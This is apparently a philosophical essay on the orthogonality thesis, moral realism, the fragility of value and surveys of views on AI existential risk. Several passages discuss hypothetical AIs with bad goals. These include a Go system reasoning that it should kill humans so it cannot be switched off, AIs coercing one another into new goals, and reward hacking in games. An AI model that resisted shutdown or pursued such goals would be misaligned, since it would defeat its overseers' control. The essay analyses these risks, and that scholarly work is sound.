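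A moral realist can also doubt that an AI would discover the moral truths. *Against Coercion* itself gives humans and AI only "a decent chance" of agreeing, because nobody knows how either would discover moral values. Häggström uses "moral cognitivism" for the assumption that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn the true morality, which is much stronger than what philosophers usually mean by the term. If moral truths are like mathematical ones, an AI might be able to learn them without feelings, since a mind with no feelings can check a proof. But if people learn what is wrong with cruelty partly by suffering and sympathising, an AI that does neither might never learn it, however intelligent it is.

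Externalists object to the step from judging to acting. They can grant that the AI knows what it ought to do and still expect it to keep making paperclips. Most forms of internalism don't rule this out either. Many internalists say only that a moral judgement motivates anyone who is psychologically normal or practically rational, and a paperclip maximiser may be neither. Others say that competing desires can defeat the motivation. For example, a smoker may sincerely judge that she ought to quit and feel some motivation to do so, but still light another cigarette. Bostrom draws on this possibility, noting that even if beliefs alone can motivate, a strong enough standing desire could override that motivation.

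Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, grants the strictest form of internalism and argues that a superintelligence still wouldn't necessarily be moral. Dung's example is the amoralist, a person who can write excellent ethics papers and give good moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strict internalists accept that such people could exist, but say that an amoralist who calls something wrong isn't making a genuine moral judgement, perhaps because he is only reporting what other people call wrong. So if a superintelligence declared that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strict internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

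Internalism therefore can't give the argument the support it needs. The more tightly internalists tie sincere judgement to motivation, the less reason there is to think that intelligence alone guarantees sincere judgement. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) holds that an AI has an ethics of its own only if it can derive moral principles, intends to act on them and can revise them when they conflict. An AI could meet the first condition and fail the second. *Against Coercion* specifies "a genuine moral agent", which seems to assume that the AI already intends to act on moral principles.

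### Realists who accept the thesis and anti-realists who reject it

An externalist moral realist can accept the orthogonality thesis, because on this view an AI could know moral truths without being motivated by them. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, because an agent might be highly intelligent in his instrumental sense but lack some other faculty needed to understand those facts.

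A forum post called *the domain of orthogonality* objects that moral truths that motivate anyone who knows them would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph of possible agents. The objection holds if general skill at finding things out is enough to learn such truths, because highly intelligent agents with bad goals would then be impossible or rare. Bostrom's reply works if learning them takes a special faculty. Moral realists disagree about which is the case.

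Someone can also doubt the orthogonality thesis and still act on it. One commentator in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 9* is inclined to believe that some moral beliefs motivate by themselves, but recommends proceeding "as if" the thesis were true because internalism and realism are both open to serious objections.

Anti-realists can reject orthogonality for reasons unrelated to moral truth. Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* relies on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts matter to a decision. A plan with only 40 yes-or-no choices has about a trillion versions, so no agent can evaluate everything it might do. Heylighen argues that an intelligence therefore needs values to narrow its options. Evolution has given living things values that direct their attention, such as a dislike of bitter berries that might be poisonous.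 Language models, he argues, can narrow their options because they absorb human values along with human knowledge.

The argument is convincing against the idea that an AI would search through every possible plan, but it doesn't show that the values narrowing the search must be humane. A burglar and a locksmith notice much the same things about a lock, and a paperclip maximiser could learn to focus on steel and ore.

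*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives a different reason why goals might depend on intelligence. AI systems in fierce competition might rewrite their own goals to influence one another, and could end up with nearly the same ones. In Häggström's example, a stronger AI whose goal is to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser. It threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts the same goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximiser agrees because that will leave more paperclips. This kind of convergence doesn't require the AIs to discover a moral truth, so the goal they end up sharing could be a terrible one.

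Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an AI's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere if orthogonality holds, and it always ends in the same place if the convergence claim holds. But there might instead be a few dozen possible end points, some good and some dreadful. Designers would then have less choice than orthogonality implies, and they would need to give the AI initial goals close enough to a good end point for it to arrive there.

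### Whether the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say the usual argument that AI might destroy humanity has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is realistic and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow.

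Müller and Cannon argue that a superintelligent AI would escape control because of its general intelligence. This intelligence would exceed that of humans in virtually every domain, so it would presumably include the ability to think about ethics. They find orthogonality plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out orders, and general intelligence to a general, who may decide that a battle isn't worth winning.

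Müller and Cannon illustrate their argument mainly with an imaginary Go-playing system called AlphaGo+++. People who warn of catastrophe suppose that it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans could improve its chances. Yet they don't expect it to conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They argue that a system that can think beyond the game well enough to plan a bank robbery should be able to go a little further and question its goal.

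Häggström answers that the system could reconsider its goal, but would need a standard for deciding whether another goal was better. A paperclip maximiser wondering whether to care about ecosystems instead could judge only by the number of paperclips, and changing its goal would usually mean fewer of them. Dung similarly separates the ability to reconsider a goal from a motive to change it. On this view the line isn't arbitrary, because the system thinks about anything that affects its chances of winning, including power supplies and human psychology, and has no reason to act on anything else. Both premises can then refer to instrumental intelligence, provided that enough of it would let an AI outmanoeuvre people.

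This answers the charge that the argument is ambiguous, but only for systems with a fixed final goal. When the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise a worthier goal and switch, Häggström replied that paperclips would then never have been its final goal. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable goals are possible. Müller and Cannon can point out that humans, the most generally intelligent agents they know of, do seem to revise their goals for moral reasons. Dung suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. That would make humans more like the paperclip maximiser, but it has trouble explaining hunger strikers and the things people say they live for.

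Müller and Cannon warn that AI is not safe even if their argument is right, because a highly capable instrumental system could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

### Whether becoming intelligent requires good goals

In a 2013 paper, Armstrong sets moral realism aside because nobody can currently settle it by observation, and asks which motivations people could build into an AI. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies even a restricted orthogonality thesis must claim that there is some goal no efficient real-world system could have. It would follow that a human society with vast resources and a million years to try would fail to build a system with that goal, and that no evolution or training could produce one. Armstrong calls these claims "extraordinarily strong".

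Armstrong's list is a good answer to anyone who thinks a superintelligence with bad goals is impossible. It doesn't address the more modest view that bad goals are possible but unlikely to come out of the training of real systems. Armstrong accepts this limit, saying that for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

People on both sides often cite clever humans as evidence. Armstrong lists scientists of every moral kind, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton and the physicist Philipp Lenard, whom he counts among those who did evil things. Dung, summarising the opposing case, cites Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis. Both sets of examples are hand-picked, and neither is much evidence about minds that lack human feelings and a human upbringing.

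Peter Railton, a moral philosopher whose work Dung discusses, offers a better reason to expect intelligent systems to be moral. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may have a common source, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. If he is right, engineers might be unable to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that language models already show considerable moral understanding, which makes them less likely to exploit badly worded instructions.

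Dung replies, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that a superintelligence could excel at moral reasoning and not care. This is a good reply to the evidence about moral understanding but a weaker one to Railton, because being responsive to someone's pain may involve being moved by it as well as noticing it. Dung says the orthogonality thesis would be refuted by evidence that a system can't learn certain abilities unless it has certain final goals.

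Dung thinks current methods suggest the opposite. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some results over others, engineers can use almost any reward. Systems trained to play video games have become extremely good at collecting points in useless ways, such as moving in circles forever. But Dung leaves open whether a wide range of rewards could also produce the broad real-world abilities of a superintelligence.

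A reward is also different from a goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, discuss the view that rewards give a system a collection of habits without becoming something it pursues. They reply that such a system might still seek power. That may be enough to justify concern about AI, but Dung's earlier evidence for orthogonality depends on a link between choosing a reward and choosing a final goal, and the reply doesn't show that this link holds.

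### Coherent agents with terrible goals

Kantians have another argument against orthogonality, which doesn't require moral facts that exist independently of agents. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts on a consistent policy is thereby committed to morality. Armstrong mentions Alan Gewirth's version because others have applied it to AI. Gewirth argues, roughly, that an agent needs freedom and some well-being to pursue any goal, so it must claim a right to both. Its only basis for the claim is that it is an agent. Other agents have the same basis, so it contradicts itself if it denies them the same rights.

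The weak point in the argument is the step from needing something to claiming a right to it. Two chess players each need to protect their king, and each can see that the other has the same need, but neither contradicts herself by attacking. An AI could likewise recognise that people have good reason to resist it and still have no reason of its own to stop.

Allan Gibbard objected to Korsgaard that it seems possible for a Caligula who aims to maximise suffering to be perfectly coherent. In a 2009 paper on such "ideally coherent eccentrics", Sharon Street accepts that this Caligula would be making no mistake, because she thinks an agent's reasons depend on what that agent already values. Everyone else could still have strong reason to stop him.

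Street's paper also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) retells Street's story of Hortense, who has the same quirk. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic, but she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen takes the story to show that some strange goals are incoherent. Street also constructs a coherent version, in which the person's mind changes every seven days so that on Tuesdays he feels pain without minding it. Petersen grants that this person is coherent, and says he has wanted to avoid distress all along.

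A coherence requirement rules out Hortense, because her Monday plans conflict with her Tuesday wishes, but not Caligula or the paperclip maximiser, whose goals are the same every day. A Kantian may still insist that Caligula and the maximiser are not fully rational, but could agree with Bostrom that they might be highly intelligent in his narrower sense.

Petersen nevertheless uses coherence to build one of the more original arguments for moral superintelligence. Goals are too complicated to program in full, so an AI must learn what its own goal is. Even a paperclip maximiser would have to decide whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a world with no paper left. Petersen proposes that the AI learn its goal by looking for the most coherent overall set of beliefs and goals. This is meant to answer the objection that an AI cannot learn its final goal, because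 any standard it used to choose between final goals would already be its real final goal, and without one its choice would be arbitrary.

Petersen goes on to argue that an AI that can copy itself will see no sharp line between its future self and its successors, or between itself and its predecessors. Its predecessors include its designers, whose goals are connected to those of other people. So to find out what it wants, the AI will try to reconcile everyone's goals, which is close to ethical reasoning. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30%, and admits that the argument doesn't cover an AI with a goal simple enough to specify in advance.

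Even 30% may be too high, because knowing where one's goals came from is no reason to adopt the goals of whatever produced them. People know that evolution shaped their desires in ways that spread their genes, and they use contraception anyway. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) still calls it unclear how any intelligent system could learn final goals, so that puzzle also remains open.

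### One good or many

Philosophers' views about what is valuable bear more on the complexity and fragility of value than their views about motivation do. Hedonists think only pleasure and the absence of pain are good in themselves, and that friendship and knowledge matter only because they improve someone's experience. Pluralists think several things are good in themselves, which might include friendship, knowledge and achievement as well as pleasure.

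Pluralism fits the complexity of value more naturally than hedonism does. Heylighen gives the example of someone deciding what to buy, who may care about price, safety, beauty and sustainability, among other things. Even with a list of 24 criteria, nobody could say exactly how elegant a product is or how much elegance is worth compared with safety. A hedonist can accept that what people care about has no short description, but hold that people are wrong about which of these things matter in themselves and that what is actually good can be described very briefly. A pluralist who recognises three goods and a simple rule for weighing them might also think that the truth about value is fairly simple.

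A short description of a goal may still be unusable by a machine. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm use thought experiments from moral philosophy to argue that it is hard to specify what people want. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Prinzing warns that an AI could find perverse ways to satisfy most of the goals people might give it. "Maximise happiness" is a short goal, but Yudkowsky imagined an AI that measured happiness by counting smiles and filled the universe with microscopic smiley faces.

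That example shows how value can be both simple and fragile. If pleasure is the only good, a universe of smiley faces that feel nothing is worthless only because it lacks conscious experience. But hedonists have to reject Yudkowsky's example about boredom, because nothing of value is missing if the mind enjoys every repetition equally. They can therefore agree that one error could ruin the future while denying that a good future depends on inheriting human values in detail.

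Hedonism can also make a universe full of happy people look like a failure. If some arrangement of matter could produce a thousand times as much pleasure per kilogram as a happy human being, that universe would achieve only a thousandth of what was possible. Bostrom has discussed such matter under the name "hedonium". Häggström points out that if hedonism is true and a superintelligence would act on the moral truth, it would have strong reasons to turn everything into hedonium, including people. The convergence claim would then be true and would lead to human extinction. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would leave the Milky Way to humans and animals and convert the other hundred billion galaxies, so a hedonist would lose only about one part in a hundred billion of the total.

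For pluralists, whether value is fragile depends on how different goods combine. If a future's worth is the sum of ten equally important goods, losing one removes 10% of that worth. If its worth is their product, even a future that achieves 90% of each good reaches only about 35% of the best possible total. Few pluralists would accept either formula as it stands, but many think that some goods depend on others, for instance that an achievement is worth much less if nobody is conscious of it. Value would then be fragile to the loss of goods that others depend on, and fairly robust to other losses.

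William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use similar reasoning about products in their 2025 work for Forethought on how good the future could be. They argue that a future close to the best achievable is a narrow target, because a single moral error could lose most of the value. For example, a rich, free and peaceful civilisation might mistreat vast numbers of digital minds, or use the resources of space in ways that do only a fraction of the good they could. They also doubt the convergence claim as applied to humans, that most people would come to agree on the correct moral view and be motivated by it.

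In arguing that value is fragile, Yudkowsky worries that a future without human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead compare futures with the best that anyone could achieve, so a future that loses most of the possible value might still be wonderful by present standards. Even people who kept full control and acted on exactly the values they hold today could fall short of that best future.

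## Estimating philosophers' acceptance from surveys of their meta-ethics

The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers have twice surveyed their colleagues about moral realism and motivational internalism, the two main premises of the argument that intelligence leads to morality. A forum writer used the first survey to estimate that about 66% of philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis. The surveys are fairly good evidence of philosophers' views on morality, but much weaker evidence of their views on the goals of machines.

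### The PhilPapers surveys

Both surveys ran on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. Bourget and Chalmers (2014) describe the 2009 survey in *What do philosophers believe?*. They invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments. Eighty of the departments were in the US or the UK, and nearly all were strong in analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities. Of those invited, 931 (47%) completed the 30 questions.

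The 2020 survey reached a broader group, including philosophers outside the English-speaking countries who publish in English. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports that 1,785 (23%) of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed at least 50 of the 100 questions.

| Accept or lean towards | 2009 (931 people) | 2020 (1,785 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral realism | 56.4% | 59.8% |
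| Moral anti-realism | 27.7% | 25.2% |
| Cognitivism | 65.7% | 63.5% |
| Non-cognitivism | 17.0% | 19.0% |
| Motivational internalism | 34.9% | 32.8% |
| Motivational externalism | 29.8% | 31.5% |

The rest gave another answer or none. Many philosophers have no firm view about moral motivation. In 2009, 15% said they were not familiar enough with the issue to answer, compared with 2.5% for realism, and most of the internalists only leaned towards internalism. In 2020, 356 people skipped the question or didn't know the issue. According to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* page, 12% of the 1,429 who responded were undecided and 6% found the question too unclear. The headline figures for 2020 (62% for realism, 41% for internalism and 39% for externalism) are higher than those in the table because they leave out people who skipped a question or didn't know the issue.

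The 2020 group was broader, so the two columns don't reliably show change over time. In departments comparable to those of 2009, realism rose from 56% to 60%, while internalism fell from 35% to 30%, falling behind externalism (33%).

Specialists in meta-ethics seem to be divided in much the same way as other philosophers. In the 2020 survey, 228 respondents named meta-ethics as one of their areas. Among respondents who took a side, Bourget and Chalmers list no statistically significant difference between specialists and non-specialists on moral realism or moral motivation, though with so few specialists, a gap of up to about seven percentage points could have gone undetected. Specialists did favour cognitivism more often (83% against 77%).

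When Bourget and Chalmers adjusted the 2020 results for gender and specialism, realism fell by two points and internalism rose by one. They could not adjust for differences of opinion between people who replied and those who didn't. The cognitivism figure is also somewhat uncertain, because about 80% of respondents chose cognitivism when the question came before one about whether concepts are innate, but only 61% did when it came afterwards. The two questions have no obvious connection, and Bourget and Chalmers leave open whether the effect is real.

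Even so, the surveys are a better guide than philosophers' impressions of one another. In 2009, 216 of the invited faculty also tried to predict the results. Their average guess was that 53% of those who took a side would be realists, when the true figure was 67%. (On internalism they were exactly right, at 54%.)

### How the forum post reached 66%

Bostrom did not name the orthogonality thesis until 2012, so no survey in 2009 could have asked about it by name. *How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis?* tries to infer the answer from philosophers' meta-ethical views. It equates the convergence claim with moral realism plus internalism, on the grounds that if both are true, a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover the objective morality and be motivated to follow it.

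The calculation has four steps:

1. Download the 2009 answers of every respondent who agreed to make them public.
2. Drop anyone who gave an "other" answer about realism, cognitivism or moral motivation.
3. Count people who chose realism, cognitivism and internalism as rejecting the orthogonality thesis.
4. Count everyone else as accepting it.

An early version of the post gave the result to 14 decimal places. The digits match 275 people out of 414, or the same multiple of both numbers.

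People who publish their answers are not a random sample, and some may not have been professional philosophers, because anyone could take the 2009 survey. Bourget and Chalmers, in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, count 3,226 respondents, of whom 1,423 were students or listed no affiliation. The post's script does not check respondents' professions.

This probably made little difference to the result. PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* give separate counts for the 931 invited faculty. Of those who took a side, 525 out of 783 (67%) were realists and 325 out of 602 (54%) were internalists. If the two views were unrelated, about 36% (0.67 × 0.54) would hold both and 64% would not, which is close to the post's figure.

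The second step is a mistake even on the author's own reasoning. An anti-realist who is undecided about motivation doesn't combine realism with internalism, so the author should have counted that person as accepting the thesis instead of dropping them. The same goes for an externalist who is undecided about realism. Correcting this for the invited faculty, while still assuming that the two views are unrelated, would raise the estimate from 64% to about 71%.

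### Why the inference fails

A larger problem is that realists who are also internalists need not expect intelligent agents to converge, since they may doubt that every such agent would discover the moral truth or let it override other goals. One reader of the post pointed out that a morality could be objectively correct without every powerful optimiser believing in it. Another replied that realists often do mean something every intelligent agent could be brought to accept. Both kinds of realist exist, and both would have chosen "moral realism" in the survey.

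Respondents also probably had humans in mind. One reader of the post thought internalism was true of almost all humans and leaned towards realism, but accepted the orthogonality thesis for AI. The post's method would have counted this reader as rejecting the thesis.

Answers to another 2020 question suggest such cases could be common. It concerns the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols, as a computer might. Of those who answered, 67% said the system doesn't understand and 18% said it does. A philosopher who thinks no computer program understands anything may also think no program can sincerely judge an act to be wrong. For that philosopher, internalism would imply nothing about what a superintelligent program would want.

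The post makes the opposite error with philosophers who reject orthogonality for reasons other than moral realism. A reader gave the example of Nick Land, who argues that the only real purposes are the ones that help with almost any goal, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Land expects intelligent agents to share these purposes, but doesn't seem to base this on moral realism. Some Kantians also think that any rational agent is committed to morality, but may call themselves constructivists (people who think moral truths depend in some way on the standpoint of agents) rather than realists. In 2020, 21% of those who answered a more detailed question about the nature of morality chose constructivism, though only some of them would be Kantians of this kind.

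The labels are ambiguous. Bourget and Chalmers used short labels without definitions, partly because longer descriptions would have brought new ambiguities. On PhilPapers' *My philosophical views* pages, where people can publish their answers, one respondent accepts externalism but would accept internalism if having an intention counted as being motivated. Another, a self-described anti-realist, allows that there may be knowable and "perfectly objective" moral facts. The post's argument, however, works only if internalism means that a moral judgement would motivate any possible agent, including a machine.

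When a reader raised several of these objections, the author called them "correct and important" and said the true figure might be from 50% to 80%. The author also suggested that most people who expect intelligent agents to share one set of motivations would regard those motivations as morality, which would make them realists of a sort. This suggestion doesn't fit Land's case well, since few people would call a drive to acquire resources morality.

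### How wide the range is

The author gave no calculation for the range of 50% to 80%. Part of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many philosophers are both realists and internalists. If a share *a* of a group are realists and a share *b* are internalists, the share who are both must lie between max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*).

In 2020, 1,067 of the 1,785 respondents were realists and 586 were internalists. These add up to 1,653, which is less than the number of respondents, so the number who were both could be anywhere from zero to 586 (33% of respondents). Leaving out people without a clear view changes these limits.

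| Who is counted (2020) | Realists | Internalists | Hold both | Do not hold both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone who completed the survey | 60% | 33% | 0–33% | 67–100% |
| People who answered the question | 62% | 41% | 3–41% | 59–97% |
| People who took a side | 70% | 51% | 21–51% | 49–79% |

The first row is exact, but the others are approximate because slightly different people answered the two questions. The last row counts only people who took a side, as the post does, and its limits happen to nearly match the post's range.

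The survey's correlations narrow this considerably. On PhilPapers' page about moral motivation, the strongest correlation between internalism and any other philosophical view is only 0.22, so its correlation with realism can't be stronger than that in either direction. For two yes-or-no answers with a correlation *r*, the share who say yes to both is

*ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)).

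With *a* = 0.70 and *b* = 0.51, this gives 36% holding both views if the views are unrelated, and 31% to 41% if *r* is between −0.22 and 0.22. The result is approximate because PhilPapers calculated its correlations on a five-point scale, from rejecting a view to accepting it. Still, among philosophers who take a side on both questions, roughly 59% to 69% probably don't combine realism with internalism.

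The estimate for orthogonality remains much less certain. Suppose that 36% hold both views, and that a share *f* of these people and a share *g* of everyone else reject the orthogonality thesis. The share who accept it is then 1 − 0.36*f* − 0.64*g*. The post's estimate of 64% assumes that *f* is 1 and *g* is 0. If *f* is 0.25 and *g* is 0.05, acceptance is 88%. If *f* is 1 and *g* is 0.4, acceptance is 38%. The PhilPapers surveys did not measure *f* or *g*.

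The higher figure seems more realistic for Bostrom's cautious version of the thesis. To reject that version, a philosopher must think that high intelligence, even in the narrow sense of skill at finding means to ends, rules out most bad goals, and many realists and internalists would probably not go that far. A lower figure is more plausible for strong orthogonality, since a philosopher might think that a mind with terrible goals is possible but would reason less well.

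The 2020 survey's question about practical reason (reasoning about what to do) may be a better guide than its questions about realism and internalism. Of the about 890 people who answered it, 39% favoured an Aristotelian view, 31% a Humean one and 19% a Kantian one. The Humean view makes orthogonality easy to accept. Aristotelians and Kantians usually think that reason can judge goals as well as means, but they could still accept the thesis because it concerns intelligence only in the narrow sense. The 31% is therefore more like a rough minimum for acceptance than an estimate of it.

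### Complexity and fragility

None of the 100 questions in the 2020 survey is about the complexity or fragility of value, but three are closely related to one or the other.

The question on moral principles is the most relevant to complexity. Of those who answered, 55% were generalists, who think that morality consists of general principles, and 34% were particularists, who doubt that any set of principles can capture it. Particularists have a strong reason to think that morality has no short description, but generalists could think so too if they believed the principles were numerous or hard to weigh against one another. Among philosophers who took a side, 76% of specialists in normative ethics, the study of how people should act, were generalists, compared with 59% of other philosophers.

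On well-being, 53% of respondents favoured an objective list, on which several things are good for people whether or not they want them. Another 19% thought that well-being consists of getting what one wants, and 13% chose hedonism or a similar view based on experience. The popularity of objective lists suggests that many philosophers reject the idea that pleasure is all that matters, but they could still think that only a few things are good for people. The question also covers only what is good for a person, whereas complexity of value is about everything people care about, including fairness and the fate of other species.

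The best evidence on fragility comes from a survey question about the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people any experiences they liked while they lay unaware in a laboratory. Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers whether they would enter it, and 77% said no while 13% said yes. The thought experiment resembles Yudkowsky's example of a mind that pursues the feeling of discovery without caring whether it discovers anything. Most philosophers seem to agree with him that something important would be missing.

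Their answers don't show how much value they think life in the machine would lack. Some may have refused because they have children to look after or wouldn't trust the machine to keep working. A philosopher who would never enter it could still think that a civilisation living happily in such machines had kept nine tenths of what makes a future good.

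## Why agreement differs between groups

Most philosophers and machine learning authors do not work on the dangers of advanced AI, but alignment researchers do. A 2021 survey suggested that alignment researchers were more worried than machine learning authors. However, neither that survey nor a similar one from 2020 included a direct question about the orthogonality thesis or the fragility of value, so they do not show whether all alignment researchers accept both claims.

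### What alignment researchers answered

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI at organisations such as OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports 44 replies, a response rate of about 38%. Respondents gave a median probability of 20% that the future would be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because of too little technical research on AI safety, and 30% that this would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

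In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median machine learning author put the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%. The two groups probably differ, but the figures are not directly comparable because the future could lose much of its value without anyone dying.

Bensinger's results are only indirect evidence about the two claims. Someone who assigns a high probability to disaster from unintended AI behaviour probably thinks that a very capable system can have bad goals, and that a great deal would be lost if it did. A low probability is much less informative, because people who accept both claims may still trust developers to get the goals right. The median of 30% therefore does not show what share of researchers accept either claim.

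The answers were also more varied than Bensinger had expected. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of a permanent, drastic loss of value from unsolved technical problems. On the survey question closest to his prediction, 11 of 19 (58%) gave a chance above 10%.

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). Of the 135 people they invited, 75 replied (56%). They asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world and leaves a future with very little that people value. In another, AI systems pursue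 goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, much as in Russell's argument.

The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals, leaving 50% for war, misuse and other causes. Individuals disagreed sharply. The median for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, but each received 70% or more from at least one respondent.

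Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario. They could have done so without coming to doubt orthogonality or fragility, because the scenario also requires a single system and a very rapid gain in abilities. Clarke and colleagues also point out that some people may have come to think other scenarios more likely.

### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

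Machine learning researchers may be less worried because they have never studied the case for concern. Field and Gates both found that people who knew the ideas were slightly more likely to accept them. If unfamiliarity is the cause, explaining the arguments should make people more worried.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how views changed among the audience at a Harvard book talk. Nate Soares presented the case that AI poses an existential risk for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

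| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views changed most, as the explanation predicts, but it does not predict that they would be about as worried as everyone else before the talk. The audience had chosen to hear about Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so sceptics unfamiliar with the subject probably did not attend. The study also had no comparison group, and people rated their earlier familiarity only after the talk. By then, those it had persuaded may have felt that they had known little before.

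A larger test found a much weaker effect. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024), members of the American public estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

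One of the eleven arguments, included as a control, was only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Readers rated it the third most compelling. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether people followed the reasoning, and some of the changes in their probability estimates may be noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice.

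The argument closest to the two claims is that people will build highly competent AI agents without working out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out this argument in full. It raised estimates of existential risk less than arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of control, such as the spread of catastrophic tools.

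In a small first round, AI Impacts had printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate while seven raised it. This is some evidence that Russell's passage would also have impressed fewer machine learning authors with a reply beneath it, although researchers may be harder to sway than the public.

### Months of argument

A few minutes' reading may not be enough to change anyone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave 169 participants much longer, from June to October 2022. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two, and others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and could earn money for persuading others.

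Rose Hadshar and the institute report that the median forecast of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. Extinction here included reducing the population below 5,000. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

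Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), one said they had waited more than a week for feedback and felt little connection to a dozen mostly anonymous teammates.

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive format, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, who were safety researchers or generalists with knowledge of AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online and held regular one-to-one video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

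The sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three said this was because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release.

Each side could list the other's best arguments much as that side would have, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain much of the gap between these 22 people. It could still matter among researchers generally, because the institute chose sceptics who had forecast below 1% in the earlier tournament, which excluded anyone that tournament had persuaded.

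This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had worked with opponents on a shared project, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

### People who already agree choosing alignment work

Alignment researchers may be more worried than others because worried people are more likely to choose the job. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 machine learning researchers are worried about AI systems' goals. If 5% of the worried and 0.5% of the rest move into alignment, the field gains 100 worried researchers and 40 others. Even though nobody has changed their mind, about 71% of these alignment researchers are worried, compared with 19% of those who stayed in machine learning.

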